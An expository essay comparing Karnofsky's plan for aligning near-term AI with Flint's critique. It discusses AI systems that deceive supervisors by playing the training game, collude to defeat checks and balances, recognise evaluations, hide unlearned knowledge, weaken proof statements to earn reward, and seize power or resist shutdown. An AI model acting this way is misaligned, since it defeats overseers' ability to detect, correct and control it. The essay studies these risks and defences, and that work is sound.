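# Alex Flint's critique of Holden Karnofsky's plan for aligning AI that arrives soon

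## Karnofsky's plan for aligning AI on a short deadline

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, even when nobody can check. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, published on 29 August 2022, Holden Karnofsky asked what an AI company could do about this problem if it were about to build extremely powerful AI. Karnofsky had earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Alex Flint, an alignment researcher backed by the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, published a short reply, *Response to Holden's alignment plan*, in December 2022. Karnofsky thinks that careful training, close inspection and AI systems that police one another might be enough to keep such AI safe. Flint thinks that people already govern one another with much the same tools, and that the resulting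 institutions have increased existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### The scenario

Karnofsky defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The 2022 post is what he calls a nearcast, which answers strategic questions as if transformative AI were to arrive very soon, in a world much like today's. This lets people reason about a situation they can picture in some detail instead of guessing about a distant future, though Karnofsky grants that people may be quite bad at reasoning about any hypothetical scenario.

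In the scenario, a fictional AI developer called Magma leads the field and has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It also has between six months and two years to put special safety measures in place before anyone else is likely to deploy such AI.

Magma trains its systems by a method that Ajeya Cotra, whose analysis of AI takeover Karnofsky builds on, calls human feedback on diverse tasks. The AI attempts many different tasks, a supervisor scores the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The "supervisor" is the whole human-controlled system that gives out rewards and penalties, which can include automated scoring and AI helpers. For the sake of the nearcast, Karnofsky accepts Cotra's conclusion that this method, if a company simply follows it to the end, produces AI that tries to overpower humanity by force. Penalising bad behaviour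 whenever it appears would not fix this, because an AI seeking control could learn to behave well for as long as someone might catch it, and to act only once it could win. An AI that did this, which Karnofsky calls "playing the training game", would look just like a safe one from the outside.

Magma may cause a catastrophe itself if it deploys powerful AI (action risk), but if it holds back, someone less careful may deploy similar AI and run the same risk or a greater one (inaction risk). Karnofsky therefore wants Magma to keep its own systems from causing a catastrophe and to use them to make a catastrophe caused by others less likely. Safe AI in wide use could patch the security holes that dangerous AI would exploit, and would compete with it for money and influence. It could also help governments monitor one another's AI projects without exposing trade secrets, or help them enforce an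 agreement, possibly by military means, though Karnofsky admits this raises concerns of its own. The defensive uses work only if the safe systems are, taken together, at least as powerful as the unsafe ones. Since the unsafe ones keep improving, Magma may have to develop and deploy more powerful safe systems many times.

### What Magma would train for

The most valuable property would be value-alignment, meaning that the AI pursues the objectives humans would want it to pursue if they fully understood its actions and reasoning. Karnofsky finds it very unclear how to train for this with human feedback. People do not know what they would want if they understood far more, so they could not tell whether an AI was value-aligned even if they could see all of its internal calculations.

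Karnofsky adds three properties that might be more straightforward. Honesty means giving non-deceptive answers to relatively simple questions. Before following an AI's advice, Magma could ask whether a given person would end up safe, well informed and free from unusual manipulation, and an honest answer would prevent many kinds of takeover. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let humans alter it or shut it down when they want to. Legibility means producing work and reasoning that humans can follow and check. Karnofsky gives the example of asking an AI for a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as the best available. An illegible AI hands over baffling software and step-by-step orders for factory workers and says that its instructions have worked before, while a legible one explains the engineering so well that a team of readers could work out the rest of the process.

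But the supervisor can only reward what looks like honesty, and an AI may look corrigible only because it can't yet reliably overpower anyone. Karnofsky sees no training method that would clearly and robustly instill any of the four properties. He would still have Magma train for all of them, at least in the naive sense of satisfying the most sophisticated supervisors it can assemble.

### Four tasks

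Magma's most basic job is accurate reinforcement, which means rewarding the AI for what it did rather than what it appeared to do. Suppose an AI writes a program that seems to work but also tampers with the development environment, so that the program's test results look better than they should. If the supervisor misses this and rewards the AI, training strengthens the AI's habit of looking for tricks that supervisors miss. Magma could split the code into pieces small enough to judge one by one. It could have two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, a technique called debate. It could also punish the offences that are hardest to detect more severely when it catches them. Even perfect reinforcement would not settle how the AI behaves outside training.

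Robustness in unfamiliar situations is meant to address that gap. A deployed AI may meet chances to seize power that it never met before. Magma cannot stage a real takeover for practice, so Karnofsky looks mainly to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and then penalise it. With enough of this training, an AI might treat every apparent opportunity to seize power as a probable trap. A more speculative version, relaxed adversarial training, would simulate inputs that nobody can produce. Karnofsky's example was to find out how the language model GPT-3 would continue a text that began with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2022.

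A footnote in the post gives a numerical example. After normal training, Magma looks for and trains out bad behaviour in the worst cases, which it estimates to be about 1% of those the AI meets in training. It then does the same for the worst 1% of those cases, and so on for five rounds in total. Since 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, Magma has in some sense trained out the worst 1 in 10 billion of the behaviours that would have appeared if training had gone on long enough.

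Karnofsky adds that the risk of catastrophe in deployment need not be that low, because deployment would probably bring situations and opportunities that were not in training. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one deployment situation in a million is of a kind that training never covered, and that the AI behaves catastrophically in a tenth of those. The failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher than 10⁻¹⁰, and more training on the same kinds of cases would not lower it. Karnofsky worries, for example, that a capable enough AI might work out that the earlier punishments belonged to training and that the opportunity in front of it is real.

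Preventing exploits is closer to ordinary security work. Magma would patch its software, restrict what its AIs can access, and watch for staff whom an AI might blackmail or persuade. It would also give its AIs less autonomy than it could, for example by requesting a readable guide to developing a technology instead of telling the AI to develop it.

Magma then has to test whether any of this works. It might take code that has already passed its checks and examine it again with a hundred times the normal effort. If such an audit finds deception, Karnofsky thinks Magma should probably conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones and warn others, rather than just penalise the behaviour and carry on. He also proposes baiting an AI by placing it in a virtual environment that it could seize. Magma would commit to spending $10 million on running the environment, whatever the AI does,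 before shutting everything down, and would not punish a takeover. An AI that wants to take over would therefore have a reason to reveal this now, since its alternative is to behave well and hope that some distant successor rewards it.

### Tools, and the use of weaker AI to align stronger AI

Several of these tasks would become easier if people could read an AI's internal states, which researchers could barely do in 2022. Magma might then detect deceptive intent directly, or even translate a whole system into code that humans can read and edit. Karnofsky warns that if Magma rewards internal states that look honest, it may teach the AI to disguise its internal states. Using the method only for tests avoids training the AI in this way, so the tests are much more likely to reveal a problem.

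Limited AI systems are another tool. Some would handle narrow problems without being aware of their own situation. Some would be myopic, pursuing immediate results and so having little reason to wait for a later opportunity. Others would be rewarded for plans that look sensible to human readers, and rarely or never for how the plans turn out. This last kind of AI can gain by fooling the person who reads its plan, but not by tampering with the outside world.

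Karnofsky's plan centres on AI checks and balances, in which Magma uses AI systems with different abilities and incentives to examine and report on one another. One system might flag another's deceptions, while others audit its training or look for inputs that make it misbehave. Even without superhuman ability overall, an AI may be better at this than a person, because it may "think like" the system it examines and notice the same opportunities for deceit. Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares humans to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child cannot judge the candidates directly, but might get them to criticise each other until only some basic factual claims are left to verify.

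These measures aim to keep supervision competitive, so that AI systems can rarely or never deceive their supervisors. Magma would proceed in small steps, starting with systems that people can still evaluate. It would use the ones it trusts to train and check slightly stronger ones, then promote those to supervisors once they have earned trust. It should never have an untrusted, poorly understood system that is vastly more powerful than its trusted ones, and it may have to stop its AIs from building improved successors that it could not supervise. This approach could still work after a sudden leap in capability, because Magma could run a powerful new algorithm on little computing power and so get a system only slightly stronger than the last. Karnofsky found this argument plausible and did not know what the counter-argument was.

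AI systems would meanwhile take over more and more of the alignment research, from finding security holes to proposing better training methods. Human researchers alone might fall behind as the systems improve, but with AI doing the work, alignment effort would grow along with AI capabilities.

### Karnofsky's own doubts

Until Magma has an AI that it can rely on, humans have the final say in the disputes that checks and balances produce. If one AI accuses another of deception, either of them may be lying. Some disputes are easy to settle. If an AI has found an input that makes another misbehave, anyone can run the input and see the result. Others are harder because humans may be unable to understand the substance, or may find the false argument more persuasive than the true one.

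The AIs might also cooperate to deceive their supervisors, which Karnofsky calls advanced collusion. He imagines an AI proposing a plan that would disempower humans, and a panel of AI critics reviewing it. A critic clever enough to see the danger may also realize that whichever AIs end up in charge could reward it for keeping quiet. A less capable critic would not realize this, but it might miss the danger too. The AIs might be able to collude without communicating if they all wanted, for example, as much reward as possible for AI systems in general. Collusion seems less likely if each AI cares only about what it personally controls.

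Karnofsky's main answer is to make the systems differ from one another. Magma can give them different information, penalise some for false alarms and others for missed problems, and train several from different random starting points in the hope that their goals differ. Even a small rise in the chance of getting caught could make deception much less worthwhile, so the arrangement does not have to be perfect. But variety also produces more false alarms, and Magma again faces the difficulty of judging them.

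Both problems may stay hidden until late, when the AIs can see and do many things that humans cannot, and a single period of successful coordination among them could be enough to corrupt the training. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Soares doubts that penalties teach AIs more than to behave well when observed. Karnofsky hopes that advanced AI will eventually discover a "decisive" alignment measure, one that makes an AI safe even without others holding it in check. If no such measure exists, or if finding it takes extraordinary capabilities, the balance could fail with each new generation of AI. Assuming an independent 5% risk per generation, the total risk over ten generations is about 40%.

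Karnofsky mostly warns against confidence about the overall odds. He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover in this nearcast under 10% or over 90%. He thinks success is more likely because there were few leading AI companies in 2022 and there is a solid hope that all of them would invest heavily in safety and accept delays. But one incautious company could be enough to cause failure, and he would expect none of his measures to save the situation if AI systems quickly became far more powerful than their supervisors.

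Karnofsky later joined the AI company Anthropic, full-time from January 2025, and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy on catastrophic risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that rigid safety commitments can backfire and that responsible companies should not generally slow down alone. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave roughly even odds of a good outcome even if humanity stays reckless, and acknowledged that he is married to Anthropic's president.

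Flint calls the 2022 proposals "the Karnofsky plan", which makes them sound firmer than they were. Karnofsky had surveyed the available strategies and explained why they "might or might not work", and he later said he preferred the word "playbook". He uses "plan" for cases where failure is the default and several particular things must all go right. Each measure in a playbook can help a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes very well, even when people badly neglect the others.

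## Flint's objection and the call for a theory of trustworthiness

In *Response to Holden's alignment plan*, Flint accepts the qualities that Karnofsky wants in an AI, because organisations look for the same ones in people. An employer wants staff who pursue the organisation's goals and who stop when a supervisor tells them to, even if they are sure they are right. Colleagues should scrutinise one another's claims, and decisions should leave a record for overseers to review. Flint objects to how Karnofsky plans to achieve these qualities. Karnofsky relies on three technologies, and Flint finds a familiar human practice behind each.

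### Three comparisons

Reading an AI's internal states is like getting to know a person. People infer someone's goals and beliefs from their behavior, and partly through sympathy, rather than from a brain scan. Flint imagines a spreadsheet of all the situations a person has faced and the choices they made. It would be informative, but most people think they can judge trustworthiness better once they understand what motivates the person. Flint argues that this is because understanding how someone makes decisions tells you more about what they will do next than a record of inputs and outputs does. Karnofsky wants to look inside AI systems for much the same reason, since an AI that is playing the training game would have a spotless record.

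Limiting AI systems is like restricting whom an organisation hires and what it lets them do. Organisations avoid putting overly sophisticated people in unsuitable positions, and they ban some conduct outright. Flint's example is sexual relations between employees, which are not always harmful but sometimes do great harm and are hard to understand and govern. People trust such bans because they know they cannot govern very complex situations and believe the ban makes the situation simple enough to manage.

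Flint compares AI checks and balances to review boards, separated departments and limits on what any one person can see or do. These aim to make following the rules the only rational choice, even for someone who is partly selfish. People trust the system because it is at least as sophisticated as any individual in it, so no individual can take it over. Flint admits that the result is often a bureaucratic maze that blocks helpful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. People put up with this because they don't fully trust individuals with power. This comparison matters most of the three because checks and balances are central to Karnofsky's plan.

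### The argument

Flint does not set the argument out in steps, but it comes down to three premises:

1. The tools that Karnofsky proposes are essentially the ones people already use to govern one another.
2. With those tools, humanity has built institutions that on net raise existential risk.
3. People should not rely on tools that failed with human institutions to make AI trustworthy.

If all three premises are true, Magma should not rely on Karnofsky's tools. AI may differ from people in ways that undermine premise 1, and the record of human institutions may not support premise 2. Flint defends premise 3 with an analogy.

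Flint describes a large ship that is slowly sinking. The people on board have organised themselves into institutions, some of which may be doing good work, but the holes keep growing. Flint thinks they would have to conclude that their approach is insufficient. It would be strange to take on new, highly intelligent passengers and coordinate them in the same way.

The analogy gives good reason to rethink the approach before the new passengers arrive, but weaker reason to give up the existing tools. A crew whose pumps are too weak would keep them running while looking for something better, because the ship might sink sooner without them. So premise 3 is plausible if it means Magma should not depend on these tools alone, but much less plausible if it means Magma should not use them.

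Flint also says the institutions have failed to meet a minimum standard of trustworthiness, which is not to take actions that "on net, risk destroying all life on the planet". The standard is so low that a regime that enslaved humanity forever would meet it, although that would be an existential catastrophe. It is still hard to meet, because an institution can fail even if all its members are honest and obedient. A laboratory whose staff all follow the rules fails if its work makes a global catastrophe more likely overall.

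Flint "very much" appreciates the idea of building a trustworthy whole out of untrustworthy AIs and thinks it could work with the right tools. A single tool that works on AI and has no real human counterpart might therefore be enough to answer the objection.

### How accurate Flint's summary is

Flint's summary is fair in outline. It covers the four properties, four requirements that match Magma's four tasks, and the three technologies. But it departs from the original in a few places, two of which affect the argument.

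Flint's largest omission is the effort to keep supervision competitive. Flint mentions AI helpers that assess other AIs, but not the step-by-step promotion of trusted systems to supervisors. This matters for premise 1 because the people in Flint's comparison have roughly fixed ability and watch one another, whereas Karnofsky wants the watchers to become more capable along with the systems they watch. Flint could reply that organisations also promote people who have earned trust. But no employer can decide in advance how capable the next recruit will be, and none of Flint's comparisons includes that kind of control.

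Flint also defines value-alignment as pursuing the supervisor's goals, whereas Karnofsky meant pursuing what humans would want with full understanding. Suppose a company's managers want to sell a laboratory tool without realising that it makes pandemics more likely. A value-aligned AI in Flint's sense would help them sell it, while one in Karnofsky's sense would take into account what they would want if they understood the danger. Flint's definition therefore makes it look more certain that AI would inherit the faults of the institutions it serves. The difference is smaller in practice, because Karnofsky doubts that Magma could train for value-alignment, and an AI that is only corrigible does defer to whoever supervises it.

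Finally, Flint presents testing as a stage between training and deployment, while Karnofsky wants Magma to test throughout. This difference doesn't affect Flint's argument, because organisations also audit people continuously and the comparison still holds.

### Why Flint reasons from history

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) explains why Flint judges a training method by the record of civilisation. In that essay, Flint tries to justify concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible, and does not assume that AI systems will have goals, that progress will be sudden, or even that humans will lose control.

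Every powerful system today needs people to run it. A court, for example, could not serve a summons if nobody turned up for work. AI may produce the first powerful systems that can run without people. Humans are good at improving whatever they can tinker with, such as aeroplanes and phones, but they have not been able to tinker with human minds. Once some powerful systems have no human parts, people can improve every part of them. Flint concludes that humans will gain power quickly for a while, whether that lasts for minutes before an AI takes over or until the end of the cosmos.

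Existential risk is far higher than it was a few thousand years ago, and Flint attributes this to the power that humans have gained since. Flint leaves the risk from AI out of this comparison to avoid arguing in a circle. Flint concludes that we should expect, by default, another quick gain in power to raise the risk again. Flint allows for exceptions and compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. This would probably go badly, but it might not if the power came slowly, as the teenager grew wiser, or if it came with a wise genie that knew the teenager's best interests and would not act against them.

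Flint doubts that humanity is being this careful. Companies seemed to him to be deploying machine learning about as fast as ordinary economic incentives would dictate. If countries were deploying nuclear weapons at a pace set by supply and demand, few people would guess that someone had chosen that pace as the wisest one.

This helps explain why Flint says so little in the 2022 reply about whether an AI would obey its supervisors. Flint had argued earlier that even an obedient AI is dangerous by default, because it quickly gives its owners a great deal of power. That argument applies to Magma, which is one more human institution. The genie is also close to what Karnofsky meant by value-alignment, so Flint's summary leaves out the part of the plan that would best answer Flint's earlier worry.

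### What the theory would have to deliver

Flint thinks people lack a theory of trustworthiness that could guide them in building single AIs and whole groups of AIs. Without one, Flint says, they are left with trial and error and copying past approaches.

Such a theory would need a definition of trustworthiness that developers can apply before a system acts. They cannot apply Flint's minimum definition this way, because it depends on a system's effect on the entire world. The theory would also have to link trustworthiness to things developers control, such as how they train an AI or which AIs report on which. It would have to explain why a system that behaves well in familiar situations will continue to do so in new ones, and when untrustworthy parts form a trustworthy whole. Developers would then need some way to confirm that a given AI meets the theory's conditions, since a deceptive AI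 would try to look as if it did.

Flint supplies none of this in the post and names no candidate theory. A remark in *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, a page of short remarks from the forum LessWrong, hints at a possible direction. Flint says there that anyone who sees other people as ruthless pursuers of goals will have no way to recognise honesty or kindness in them, and suggests finding a way to trust something other than a person's particular beliefs or goals. The remark is about people, and Flint does not say how it would apply to a machine.

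There is still a strong reason to want a theory. Trial and error works when people survive the errors, and an AI takeover might leave no survivors. Trial and error is also slow at ruling out rare failures. If Magma runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that an AI fails less than once in ten million cases, it would need about 30 million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for situations like the ones it tested, and only if the AI did not behave differently when it suspected a test.

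But theory often grows out of trial and error. The Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel before anyone had an adequate theory of lift. Karnofsky tries to work this way too, taking small steps to keep errors small enough to survive.

Magma's deadline of two years at most is a harder problem for Flint. Flint describes alignment research as "a long slow slog" towards an insight that is very hard to see, and says that people who made real progress seem to have stared at the problem for long periods. If that is right, Magma will probably have no theory when it needs one, and Flint does not say what it should do then. Holding its AI back would still leave the inaction risk, which Flint's reply does not discuss. The call for a theory makes more sense as advice for the years before such a deadline, or as a reason to avoid ending up in Magma's position.

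Like Flint, Karnofsky wants something better than checks and balances. The decisive alignment measure he hopes for would do much of what Flint wants from a theory, at least for a single AI. But Flint wants the theory first, to guide the building of advanced AI, while Karnofsky would build advanced AI in small steps and hope that the AIs find the decisive measure.

Flint has given a reason to doubt that they would. Even a very intelligent person could not become a world expert at a game without learning its rules or playing it, and a language model likewise needs some contact with a problem to solve it. A commenter, NickGabs, replied that the difficulty lies in the alignment problem, not in the AI. A superintelligent model that knew everything people know should be able to judge alignment research at least as well as they can, but it would lack feedback from reality about whether its ideas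 work. This reply seems right, and it also counts against Flint's remedy, because human theorists lack the same feedback.

### A modern test: proofs about software

People can use an AI's mathematical proof without trusting the AI, because a simple program can check every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

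The project started from fuzz tests, a pure form of trial and error in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned the expected results of 239 such tests into precise statements that the compiled programs will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. The work took a few weeks.

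The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all, but the proofs do. Flint hopes a theory would bring this kind of advantage over trial and error. The project also supports Karnofsky's position, since an AI did the hard work quickly and nobody had to trust the AI to accept the result.

However, the guarantees apply only to the chosen entry points, and to a model in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. EconoTimes notes that they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. A program that returns a wrong answer could still satisfy a no-crash guarantee.

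Every proof of this kind has a related limit. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but it cannot check whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the theorem states what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in such proofs, described this limit in *The proof is in the spec* three weeks before Anthropic's announcement.

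One of Tolmach and Klaus's examples starts from the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI system that translates mathematics into formal language turned the claim into a provable theorem by making *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. This is Karnofsky's problem of accurate reinforcement again, because someone still has to check that a proof, even a flawless one, proves the right thing. Anthropic's project reduced this danger by taking its statements from existing tests and proving them about compiled code, though people still have to trust its model of the chip and of Linux.

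*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal, reports about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine-code definitions. For every 250 lines of proof, roughly one line must still be checked some other way, because the proof checker cannot verify it. That is a very good ratio, but it was possible only because cryptographers had already worked out what it means for a messaging system to be secure. One of the properties proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read that user's old messages.

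Nobody has a comparable definition of a trustworthy AI. Proofs like these could help Magma close the security holes that an AI might exploit, which is one of Karnofsky's four tasks. A developer could prove that the software running an AI never crashes, but that would not show whether the AI deceives its supervisors. Flint's minimum definition also concerns the fate of all life on Earth, which no model of a chip and an operating system includes.

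## Whether checks on AI are the same as checks on people

The one substantive comment on *Response to Holden's alignment plan* disputes Flint's first premise, that Karnofsky's tools are essentially the ones people already use on one another. The commenter points out that developers can combine organisational methods with the training methods that exist for AI, which nobody can do with people. Flint discussed the post at a live event on 24 December 2022 but could not record it because of technical difficulties. Flint does not seem to have answered the comment in writing, nor does Karnofsky seem to have replied publicly to the post.

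The commenter is right that AI differs from people in this way, but whether the difference helps depends on why the tools failed with people. If a bank collapsed because one trader hid enormous losses, a tool that revealed the trader's intentions would have saved it, but the same tool would have changed nothing if everyone had honestly carried out a reckless strategy. Karnofsky's tools mostly target hidden intentions, so any feature of AI that makes intentions easier to find or change makes the tools more effective.

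### Training, and what it teaches

An employer can reward, persuade or dismiss people but can't directly change their characters. A developer comes closer to doing this with an AI. Training software calculates how each of the billions of numbers inside the model affected its score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve its score next time. If the result is bad, the developer can return to a saved copy and try something else.

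Karnofsky would also use this freedom for research. Magma could train many weaker systems, varying the accuracy of supervision, the severity of penalties and the size of the model, and measure how often each one misbehaves. Nobody could raise the same employee in ten different ways and compare the results. Karnofsky hopes the experiments would reveal "scaling laws for alignment", patterns in which kinds of AI are most dangerous. These patterns would supply a small part of the theory that Flint wants. But the AIs that matter most are those that understand their situation and have a real chance of overpowering their supervisors. Karnofsky thinks these are unlikely to be safe to experiment on, so Magma would have to extrapolate from weaker systems.

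Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that training gives developers this much control. His objection is unrelated to Flint's post. MIRI's *Truth and Advantage* explains that the objection grew out of notes he wrote on a draft of another essay by Karnofsky. Karnofsky then summarised the debate in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*.

The two men considered an AI trained to do alignment research well enough to make a real difference. Soares argues that such a researcher must often abandon a failed approach, ask what the original goal was and look for another way to reach it. An AI that is good at this will tend to notice that gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and the like help with almost any goal. Its overseers will penalise the dangerous actions they see. They want the AI to learn never to take such actions, but Soares thinks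 it will probably learn to avoid actions that look dangerous to overseers who can penalise them. Both lessons produce the same behaviour throughout training, but an AI that has learned the second could act dangerously once it is too powerful for anyone to stop.

Karnofsky thinks it may be possible to train AIs to help a great deal with alignment research without making them dangerous in this way. The disagreement is hard to settle by argument because it depends on how much of this goal-directed reflection is needed for useful research.

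Flint reasons from the record of human institutions, so a better record would weaken the argument, but Soares's objection would stand even if every human institution were trustworthy. It also suggests that checks may work less well on AI than on people. People also learn to behave when someone is watching, as drivers do when they slow down for speed cameras, but most people have a conscience too, and an inspector is rarely the only thing that keeps an employee from doing something terrible. Nobody knows whether training gives an AI anything equivalent. If it does not, premise 1 is false, but in a way that makes Karnofsky's position harder to defend.

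### Reading internal states

If developers cannot tell from good behaviour whether an AI is safe or only careful to appear safe, they need to look inside it. They can record every number that an AI computes, but they have struggled to work out what the numbers mean.

Much of this work concerns neurons, the units in a network that each respond to something in the input and pass on a signal. Researchers came to believe that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they run short of neurons, an idea called superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If networks really did this, nobody could interpret them without first building a second model to separate the concepts.

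In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original examples. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. What other neurons detect seems to expand by association. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

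In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. They estimate that roughly 90% of these signals have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak signals the researcher includes.

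In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result at Anthropic by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks confusing from its inputs alone, because it responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it adds the name John. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

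Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, bears more directly on Soares's worry. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models score worse on questions about the subject, so they seem to have forgotten it. But most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helps to show how. Training had changed what the models displayed more than what they contained, and inspection could reveal the difference. The models need not have been scheming for this to happen. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into other models.

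This is an advantage over getting to know a person, but it is far from a lie detector. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are easier to reconcile than they seem, because researchers can know what individual neurons respond to without understanding what the model is doing. For example, a neuron that responds to lying could be active because the AI is lying or because it is reading a detective novel.

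Larger models are also harder to inspect, because they give an inspector much more to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any moment. In one model they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of the network chosen for each piece of text, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models of different sizes needed if the same rise in error was allowed. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. Human inspectors could not keep up, so Magma would need AI inspectors, which it would also have to trust.

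### Testing the same AI many times

Magma can start a thousand copies of an AI from the same state, change one detail of the situation for each, and compare what they do. None of the copies remembers the other tests. An employee would remember them, so a company that repeatedly left the same safe unlocked in front of the same employee would learn very little after the first few times.

How much Magma learns from testing an AI depends on whether the AI can recognise the tests. Suppose an AI would abuse 1% of the opportunities it believes are real (an invented figure). If it believes every test is real, 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises nine in ten tests and behaves well in those, Magma needs about 3,000 for the same chance. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, no number of tests will catch it.

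In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The problem has grown since then. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026, records more signs that the model recognised evaluations.

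Here AIs resemble people again, since a restaurant also cleans its kitchen when it knows that an inspector is coming. But Magma can run far more inspections than any restaurant faces, which makes real opportunities harder to identify. If Magma stages 1,000 opportunities to seize power for every real one, an AI that recognises 90% of the staged ones is left with 100 that it can't distinguish from the real one. Any opportunity that seems real then has only about a 1% chance of being real, and an AI that fears getting caught should not take it. If the AI recognises 99.9% of the staged ones, only one remains for each real one, and the chance rises to 50%. Because AIs are easy to copy, testing deters them much more strongly than it deters people, but the deterrent weakens quickly as they get better at spotting tests.

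### Setting AIs to watch one another

Checks and balances resemble human practice most closely, though Magma would have unusual control over its reviewers. It could disable random parts of one reviewer's network, or let another see the internal states of the AI under review. Karnofsky also wants some reviewers that raise an alarm only about serious problems and are nearly always right when they do. Magma could act on a single warning from one of these even if no human could follow its argument. Less reliable reviewers would still be useful in large numbers, because Magma could become more cautious as more of them objected.

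The same technology that lets Magma vary its AIs also makes it cheap to run many copies of one, which undermines having AIs check each other. Suppose a reviewer misses a particular kind of flaw 20% of the time. Five reviewers who err independently would all miss it only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). Five copies of the same AI may all err on the same cases, which would keep the risk close to 20%. Human reviewers share blind spots too, but they differ more from each other and from the person they review than copies of an AI do. Copies may also share goals, which would give them a reason to protect one another that separate departments usually lack.

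AIs could have ways of joining forces that people do not. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that several AIs might build a single successor to represent their combined goals, or even merge their minds. Rival politicians who form a coalition have to worry that their partners will later break the agreement. A jointly built successor might remove much of that worry for AIs. This remains speculation, but the independent evaluator METR found a simpler form of coordination in August 2026, among AI agents that were supposed to be isolated.

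The checks could still have some value even if AIs collude. Karnofsky expects that AIs rewarded for finding security holes would report some real ones, even if they hid the most important ones. He is less sure what happens when AIs disagree and people have to decide which is right.

Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues tested a version of this problem in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but could see quotations that software had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without help. Judges became more accurate when the experimenters made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several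 drafts of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This suggests that the debater arguing for the right answer had an advantage.

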